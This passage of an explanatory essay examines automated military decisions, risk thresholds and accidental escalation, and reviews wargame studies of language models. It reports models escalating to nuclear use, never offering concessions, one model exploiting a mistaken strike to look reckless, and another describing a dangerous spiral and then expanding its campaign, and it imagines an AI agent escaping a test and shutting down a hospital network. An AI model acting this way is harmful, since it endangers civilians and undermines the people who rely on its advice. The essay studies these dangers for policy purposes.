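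NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, argues that taking American and Russian missiles off "prompt-launch" postures would give leaders more time. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Barrett and colleagues found through modelling that lowering alert levels part of the time would reduce the risk of inadvertent war. According to the same summary, further analysis should examine the effect on other risks, such as deliberate war, before anyone recommends this. That caution is reasonable, because a lower alert level could raise the chance of missing a real attack.

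### Whether war defeats the calculation

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, doubts that leaders can make decisions about war in this way. Success depends on morale, will and luck, which nobody can convert into a percentage. In 2022 many Russian and Western experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. American leaders in Vietnam had plenty of statistics but underestimated how long their opponents would keep fighting.

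Renic also thinks that leaders may get a correct forecast about the wrong question. NATO's military victory in Libya in 2011 was never in doubt, but the country collapsed afterwards. He worries that software would make leaders more confident about the outcomes they can measure and less likely to ask what a just peace would require. It might also strengthen "action bias", the tendency to act rather than do nothing, which makes goalkeepers dive for a penalty instead of standing still. Filler shares part of this worry, arguing that uncertainty has historically restrained leaders and that a precise-looking forecast could make a pre-emptive attack seem like ordinary risk management.

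The usual reply is that leaders cannot avoid a threshold by refusing to calculate one. A president who launches after a single warning from the illustrative system is acting as if a missed attack were at least 100 times as bad as a mistaken launch, while one who waits for 99 per cent certainty is acting as if a mistaken launch were about 100 times as bad as a missed attack. Not writing the number down only makes it harder for advisers, legislators and the public to object to it.

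Every decision implies a comparison of costs, but that does not mean anyone can estimate the probability of an attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell needed 103 assessments to represent Japan's intentions. Describing how the carriers might move would have taken about 776 more, so they used a rule of thumb instead. Another analyst could defend different numbers for many of these assessments.

A calculation can still be useful if its conclusion holds across the plausible range of inputs. In the warning example, the prior probability of an attack might be anywhere from one in ten million to one in 100,000 per check. One warning would then have between a 0.1 and a 9 per cent chance of being real, which is too low for a leader who requires 50 per cent. Two independent warnings would raise the chance to between 91 and 99.9 per cent. That would be enough for the same leader, but whether it would be enough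 for one who requires 95 per cent depends on where in the range the prior lies.

Renic's objection is therefore much stronger against a forecast of how a war will go than against a false-alarm rate, because engineers can count false alarms but cannot test how long an enemy will fight. His main practical recommendation, keeping some slack in the process so that people have time to deliberate, is also consistent with the calculation about the extra minute. His real disagreement with that calculation is over how to value the harms, since deciding how much a life or a country's independence is worth is a political judgement that software cannot make for a government.

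### Whose lives count

Suppose an automatic air-defence battery guards a base with 300 soldiers, near a route that airliners from a neutral country use. A missile that got through would kill all 300, and firing at an airliner by mistake would kill 150 passengers. If every life counts equally, the threshold for firing is a 33 per cent probability that the target is a missile (150 ÷ 450). If the government counts each foreign passenger as a third of a soldier, the threshold falls to 14 per cent. Lowering the threshold transfers risk from soldiers to passengers, though the engineers might record it as a change in sensitivity.

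The threshold would be much higher if the base contained only unmanned aircraft, because a missed attack would destroy only machines. Filler argues that remote warfare removes the danger that once made attackers hesitate, and leaves restraint to depend on institutional discipline. Distance also weakens the case for firing in self-defence. A force that replaces soldiers with machines has less to lose by waiting, so it ought to raise its threshold for firing.

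Strategic effects can change the answer even more. If shooting down the airliner carried a 10 per cent chance of a war that would kill 10,000 people, C(false) would rise by 1,000 expected deaths and the threshold would be 79 per cent. A battery commander whose job is to protect the base may not think about that war at all. Somebody responsible for relations with the neutral country therefore has to help set the threshold.

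Third countries may bear a large share of the danger, from fallout, falling debris or the loss of airliners, and usually have no say. Junior operators may be far from the fighting, but Filler notes that watching people for a long time before and after a strike can cause lasting moral distress. They may also take the blame for a mistake. A supplier mostly risks money and reputation, and can charge a higher price to cover part of the loss.

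Philosophers disagree about how much risk soldiers should take to protect foreign civilians. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that they must accept some extra risk to avoid killing civilians. In 2005 Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, writing about Israel's fight against terrorism, argued that a state should put its own soldiers' safety ahead of that of civilians who are near terrorists in territory it does not control. Even on that view, it is hard to see why passengers from a neutral country, who have no connection with the enemy, should count for less.

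### Four rules and one airliner

Suppose the government expects an attack on the base for two weeks and switches the battery to automatic. It warns airlines, which could detour their 20 daily flights for $5,000 each, or $1.4 million over the two weeks. For $2 million, the battery's manufacturer could have added a receiver that recognises civilian aircraft more reliably, but the government did not order one. Most airlines do not detour, and on the ninth day the battery shoots down an airliner and kills its 150 passengers. Four rules for assigning the risk give different answers.

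**Whoever controls the risk should bear it.** The government chose the battery's location, mode and threshold, so it should pay. This rule is fair as long as control means the power to make those choices. If control means only the ability to switch the battery off, the rule could put the burden on the sergeant, who had that ability but no reason to use it.

**Whoever profits from the risk should bear it.** The manufacturer might have earned $10 million from the sale. Compensation at $2 million per death would total $300 million and could bankrupt the company. The threat of such claims would encourage manufacturers to include the better receiver. But the government and its soldiers gained far more from the battery than the manufacturer did, and a government that never had to pay would have less reason to set the threshold carefully.

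**Whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply should bear it.** The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in 1970. Under this rule, the airlines should bear the risk here, because the detours cost $1.4 million and the receiver would have cost $2 million. If the threat had lasted three weeks, the detours would have cost $2.1 million and the receiver would have been cheaper, but nobody could have known beforehand how long the threat would last. The rule reduces the total cost of accidents, but it can make people pay to avoid a danger that others created for their own benefit.

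**Whoever consented to the risk should bear it.** The soldiers joined an army, but most passengers probably never heard the warning. The government should therefore have kept the battery in manual mode and left the soldiers more exposed. This is the best rule for the passengers, but it is weaker if the soldiers are conscripts, who did not choose to join. Applied strictly, it would also forbid almost any weapon that could hit a foreign civilian by mistake.

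The third rule is the best guide to who should take the precaution, and the first rule is the best guide to who should pay for it. The airlines should have detoured, and the government should have reimbursed them. Reimbursement would have cost the government $1.4 million, far less than compensation for one lost airliner. An airline that took the money and flew the old route anyway would share the liability. Consent is more useful as a limit on how much danger a government may transfer to strangers to protect its own forces. Profit is more useful as a reason to make the manufacturer pay if it hid a defect.

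### Who signs for a weapon's risks

Risk acceptance is a named official's formal decision that a force may run a known risk. The Pentagon has long required it for hazards in its equipment, separately from the senior review of autonomous weapons. Under a safety standard called MIL-STD-882E, engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they cannot, they rate how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. The combined rating determines who has to sign, under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020):

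| Risk level | A hazard with this rating | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| High | Catastrophic, occasional | The acquisition executive of the military service or of the whole department |
| Serious | Catastrophic, remote | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees several programmes |
| Medium | Catastrophic, improbable | The program manager |
| Low | Negligible, occasional | The program manager |

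Very senior officials sign for the highest level of risk. Under the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5100.24B* (2007), for example, an assistant secretary accepted high risks. In November 2025, Hegseth announced that program executive officers, who sign at the middle level, would become "portfolio acquisition executives", each of them a "single accountable official", according to Lopez's *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (2026). The Air Force made the change on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026).

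The procedure has several good features. The official must sign before anyone is exposed to the hazard. For serious and high risks, a representative of the forces that will use the equipment must formally agree, which gives the soldiers a kind of consent by proxy. If accident reports later show that a risk is higher or lower than engineers thought, an official must accept the revised risk, according to the standard's text in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. An official would therefore have to sign again if the false-alarm rate rose.

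It works less well for dangers as large and rare as an accidental war. In the ratings from a conference presentation by NDIA, an American defence industry association, a catastrophic hazard falls to "medium" once engineers judge it improbable. The standard's catastrophic category starts at a single death, so a fatal accident on a test range and a war get the same severity rating. A one-in-a-million chance of a war that kills 100 million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths, but a program manager could sign off on it. For a system that could start a war, the worst outcome should determine who signs off, however improbable the engineers think it is.

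The officials who sign also have a reason to favour speed. Army Times' *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp* (2025) reports that Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, told reporters the new executives would have more freedom to trade off requirements so that systems arrive on time, as part of a shift from "a culture of compliance to one of calculated risk-taking". Taking such risks is sensible if someone has assessed them. But an executive whose superiors judge him on delivery dates gains from accepting a risk that soldiers and foreign civilians will bear, so an official with no stake in the schedule should also have to approve it.

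The Pentagon added civilian harm to the safety standard in September 2023. Engineers should now identify requirements for reducing it and pass them on to subcontractors (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*). This helps at the design stage, but nobody has to agree on behalf of foreign civilians before an official accepts the remaining risk. The standard may change further, since a working group had found 62 gaps in it by October 2024 (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*).

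*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) handles software more carefully, classifying it partly by whether anyone could detect a fault and intervene in time. Software is "autonomous" if it controls dangerous equipment and nobody could do this. The category and the severity of an accident together determine how rigorously engineers must analyse and test the software.

By that definition, the software behind the standing order for automatic retaliation would count as autonomous despite its 40-second countdown, because the duty officer had no way to detect the mistake. Software that only supplies information for critical decisions can go in a less demanding category if it has several independent safeguards. A targeting system whose reviewers all rely on the same database would not qualify.

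Engineers can apply all of this to their own country's system and still miss a danger that arises only when it interacts with an enemy's, because they do not know the enemy's thresholds. No official on either side accepts responsibility for how the two systems will react to each other.

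## Escalation when both sides delegate

Suppose two rival countries, North and South, each keep uncrewed warships in the same strait. Each navy lets its ships respond to threats by themselves and has tested them well. Then a transmitter on one of South's ships develops a fault.

| Time | What happens | What it looks like to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The faulty transmitter blinds a northern radar | Jamming before an attack |
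| 5 seconds | A northern ship switches on the radar that guides its missiles | Preparation to fire |
| 10 seconds | South's network jams that radar and opens the doors of missile launchers on the coast | A government getting ready for war |
| 20 seconds | The northern ship fires at the launchers | A first strike |
| 3 minutes | North's leader answers the telephone | Nothing, because South has not heard from her yet |

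Each automatic response raises the other side's estimate of the probability of an attack, until that estimate passes the threshold for firing. South's officers saw a northern ship aim its missiles and shoot, and would naturally assume that somebody in North's government had ordered it, though nobody had. A human captain might have radioed the southern ship or waited to see whether the noise stopped, and South could have taken the wait as a sign of restraint. North's leader can still call to say she does not want a war, but her other ships follow the same rules and may fire again while she is talking.

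### Why testing each system alone is not enough

A simple model shows how both navies could have tested their ships honestly and missed the danger. Let a be the strength of North's response relative to whatever provoked it, and b the strength of South's. One round, in which each side responds once, multiplies the strength of the exchange by a × b:

strength after n rounds = starting strength × (a × b)ⁿ

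If each side responds 20 per cent more strongly than it was provoked, to show that it can't be intimidated, the exchange becomes 1.44 times as strong with each round of two responses. After ten rounds, which take 50 seconds at five seconds a round, it is about 38 times as strong as at the start.

North may have tested its ships against a simulated opponent that responds at half strength. Each round would then shrink the exchange to 0.6 times its previous size, leaving less than 1 per cent of it after ten rounds. South could run the same test and get the same reassuring result, but neither side would have tested its ships against the other's.

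Nobody can measure real hostilities on a single scale, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The model still implies that one side can stop the growth without the other's help. If South responds at 1.2, North needs to respond below about 0.83. The model also implies that a policy of matching the enemy exactly is not necessarily safe, because if both sides overestimate each blow by 20 per cent, the exchange grows just as fast as before.

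### The flash crash

Stock markets have already had an accident of this kind. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points below its opening level, much of that within a few minutes, and recovered most of the loss by the end of the day. American regulators traced the crash to an investment company selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. Its algorithm set the pace of sales by recent trading volume, regardless of price.

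High-speed traders' programs bought some of the contracts and began to resell them to one another. In 14 seconds they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The volume was mostly the same contracts changing hands, but the selling algorithm responded to it by selling faster. Then the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The cause remains partly in dispute, because the exchange questioned how much that one order had mattered and a British trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders.

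The algorithm sold more in response to activity that its own sales had helped create, much as North's ship responded to launchers that South had readied because of North's radar. But a market crash is easier to stop and reverse than a military escalation. An exchange can halt all trading at once, and the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, whereas no authority can pause two navies and nobody can cancel a missile strike. Falling prices also eventually attract buyers, while a country under attack has no comparable reason to calm down.

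In one respect, the comparison with the flash crash exaggerates the dangers of war. Ships and missiles take minutes or hours to reach their targets, a delay that high-speed trading doesn't have. The flash crash is therefore a better guide to cyber attacks and jamming than to a naval battle.

### Wargames with automated forces

In 2020 the RAND Corporation published a wargame in which human players commanded highly automated forces in a future crisis in East Asia. The speed of the automated systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their forces had in order to show resolve and threaten the other side. The researchers concluded that machines might be worse than people at recognising an opponent's attempts to calm a crisis.

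This was a single game in which people decided what the imaginary machines would do. It was a good way to discover a problem, but it can't show how likely the problem is.

By 2024 researchers could use language models as players in war games. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, each time having eight copies of one model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and more sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Companies have since replaced all of these models several times, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

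In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer and more demanding test. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, in 21 games with 329 turns. The two players moved simultaneously. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

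At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and 16 games included a threat of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

The results depended heavily on who was playing whom. One scenario tested whether a country would stand by an alliance:

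| Players | Highest level reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Tactical nuclear use | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself | Nuclear signalling, with no weapon used | 40 turns |

Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would have thought it very safe. These are single games, so chance may explain some of the difference. But as in the model of the two navies, a player's behaviour in one pairing was a poor guide to what would happen in another.

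GPT-5.2 also escalated further in games with a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost every game against another model. With one, it won 75 per cent, and its median peak escalation level rose from nuclear signalling to above a strategic nuclear threat. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

Payne also added accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and only that player knew it was a mistake. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of the games. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war. A few of Payne's footnotes describe this as GPT-5.2's own choice, but his main account clearly attributes it to the accident.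 Players did not always try to correct the impression their accidents gave. Gemini, for example, planned to hold on to captured territory by using the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it.

### What a game shows about an adviser

Payne points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A government is more likely to use one to draft options for a leader, and his games can reveal weaknesses in such a draft. A model that never chooses a concession may also leave concessions off the list it gives a president. The president could ask for one, but under pressure might not notice that none was listed.

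A model can also describe a danger well and then recommend something that makes it worse. In one game between two copies of Claude, one copy wrote that both sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then ordered an expanded nuclear campaign. A staff officer who read only the analysis would think the model was cautious. Evaluators should therefore give little weight to how wise a model's reasoning sounds, and should compare what it recommends with and without a deadline and against several different opponents.

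The games are much weaker evidence about how often states would use nuclear weapons. The models faced no voters or generals, and no one would die from their decisions. Their instructions also encouraged risk-taking. Some scenarios presented an opportunity as one that might not come again, and one of the two leaders had a risk-tolerant personality. Victory depended on territory and on knocking out the opponent. Experts given the same instructions might have behaved more aggressively than they would in office, and Payne had no human players to compare with the models.

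A real leader can also reject the advice, which gives some protection against a bad recommendation. That protection is weaker if the leader has two minutes to decide, or if the enemy's leader is reading similar advice from a similar model.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

Some strategists think automatic responses make war less likely. Their best argument comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. A leader's threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. In 1960 Schelling described a more believable alternative, the "threat that leaves something to chance". The leader does something that creates a risk of war, which both sides share until one backs down. Schelling compared this to two climbers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither believes the other will jump, but one can frighten the other by stepping closer to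 where the ground is loose.

An enemy who doubts that a president would carry out a nuclear threat may still fear an automated system that the president cannot stop in time. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

Payne's own results are less encouraging. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes, and after 18 per cent of actual nuclear uses. But his players could always choose not to carry out a threat, so the games did not test the commitment that Schelling's argument requires.

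The argument is weakest when something other than the enemy triggers the system. Suppose North has announced that its ships will fire automatically if South attacks, and South keeps its forces at home out of fear. If a transmitter fault then causes the ships to fire, South comes under attack even though it did what North wanted. Threats can't prevent technical faults, and if South's leaders learn that compliance does not protect them, they have less reason to comply next time.

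The deterrent benefit of automation also has to outweigh the risk of accidental war. Suppose each side's system has a 0.1 per cent chance per day of firing by mistake, and that any such mistake would start a war. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance that at least one system fires by mistake is about 6 per cent. Automation would therefore have to lower the chance of a deliberate attack by more than about six percentage points to reduce the overall danger. If both countries left their systems on all year, the chance of an accidental war would be about 52 per cent, and for most of that time there would be no planned attack to deter.

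By Schelling's logic, a government should switch on such a system only during a crisis, tell the enemy, and switch it off when the enemy backs down. A secret system, as Perimeter was for years, cannot frighten anyone who does not know about it. But during a crisis, commanders are also most likely to believe false alarms, and unusual activity is most likely to trigger them.

The argument has a further problem when both sides use it. Schelling's threat works by leaving the enemy the last chance to avoid disaster. If North and South both give up control in the same week, each expecting the other to stop, neither leader has that chance.

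### Losing the habit of restraint

Machines could also weaken restraint long before a crisis. In Cambridge's 2026 special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, scholars of international relations argue that states learn restraint as institutions. A government that other countries condemn for an unlawful war may hold an inquiry, change its procedures and train its officials differently. If officials increasingly rely on software to judge whether an attack is coming and whether force is necessary, they get less practice at making and defending those judgements. When other countries criticise a decision, fewer people in the ministry then understand how it was made, and the state finds it harder to learn.

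The software learns from past cases, but ideas of what justifies a war keep changing. A model trained on decades of conflicts might classify a war as justified on grounds that most governments no longer accept.

A defender of AI advice could reply that officials have talked themselves into bad wars without it. Software might prompt them to consider whether force is a last resort, and updating it could be quicker than changing a ministry's culture. AI advice could either strengthen or weaken restraint. The argument in the special issue is conceptual, and no state is known to have relied on such software for long enough to measure whether that state's restraint has declined.

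The nearest evidence comes from language models and concerns targeting. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three attacked civilian targets. Llama did so about 3.5 times per simulation and Gemini about 0.9 times, so a military's choice between them would affect the danger to civilians. The average score for how much civilian harm the models were willing to cause rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. The models may have been responding to a worsening war, as people do, but a commander who approved the software after seeing only its first few recommendations would have judged it too favourably. Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

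A ministry could also test whether its officials are losing skills. Once a year it could give the same crisis to two teams, one with the software and one without, and ask outside lawyers to judge their reasons for using force or holding back. If the team without the software did worse every year, the ministry would have early warning that its officials were losing the skill.

### Pauses and limits

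A deliberate delay would give North's leader time to step in. North's ships could dodge, jam and shoot down incoming missiles at any time, but would have to wait ten minutes before firing at anything on land unless a commander approved it sooner. In the earlier example, the leader answered the telephone after three minutes, so she would have had seven minutes left to find out about the transmitter and call South.

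The pause gives South a chance to attack. The danger is serious if North's forces would not survive ten minutes, but small if most of them would. Limiting the pause to steps that widen the war also reduces the danger, because the ships can still defend themselves. North does not need South to adopt the same rule, since the exchange cannot grow while one side holds back.

If the ships fire at the end of the ten-minute pause unless someone stops them, the pause creates a deadline. Half of Payne's 12 games with deadlines ended within two turns of the time limit, two of them with a nuclear strike on the final turn. The rule should therefore be that the ships fire at land targets only if a person orders it.

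Governments could also tell each other in advance what their automatic systems will and will not do. If South knew that northern ships always switch on their missile radars when something jams them, its officers would be less likely to take the radar as a sign that North had decided to attack. A partial precedent is the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned simulated attacks on each other's ships.

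Notified limits are hard to verify because a navy can change its software overnight. An enemy can also learn from them how close it can come without drawing fire. And a government that had attacked on purpose could blame its machines. For these reasons, notifying a few simple limits that the other side can observe would be better than exchanging the full rules for firing. One such limit could be a minimum distance that uncrewed ships keep from crewed ones.

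### Hotlines and the US-China dialogue

A hotline helps only if somebody answers it and has the power to stop the machines. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and China declined. Even when someone answers, the other side will not believe a general for long if he promises restraint while his ships continue to fire.

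The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held a dialogue on AI within their trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that after Xi's visit to Washington later that month, China's foreign ministry announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit did not produce a formal AI agreement.

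The governments still had to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo suggests one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites or networks in the other country. He says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

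This channel could prevent some accidental wars. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital's network, a prompt warning would give Beijing a reason not to treat the shutdown as an attack. The channel would help much less in the strait, where the systems belong to the armed forces and each side wants to keep its systems' behaviour secret. The officials publicly leading the talks run economic policy, so both countries would also need to connect the channel to military commanders who can switch systems off.

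Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI should always remain under human control, which is much vaguer.

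TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Even read strictly, the understanding does not cover the way most accidental escalation begins. A burst of jamming, a radar switched on or a single shot by an uncrewed ship is not a "major military operation". The word "involved" is also weak, because it could cover an officer who turned the system on last week.

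In November Bessent said he also expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). UDN reports that the next round is set for 27 November.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. American and Chinese officers could usefully work through some in the dialogue without either side revealing its software. They could take an invented incident like the one in the strait, separately write down what they would think at each step, and then compare answers.
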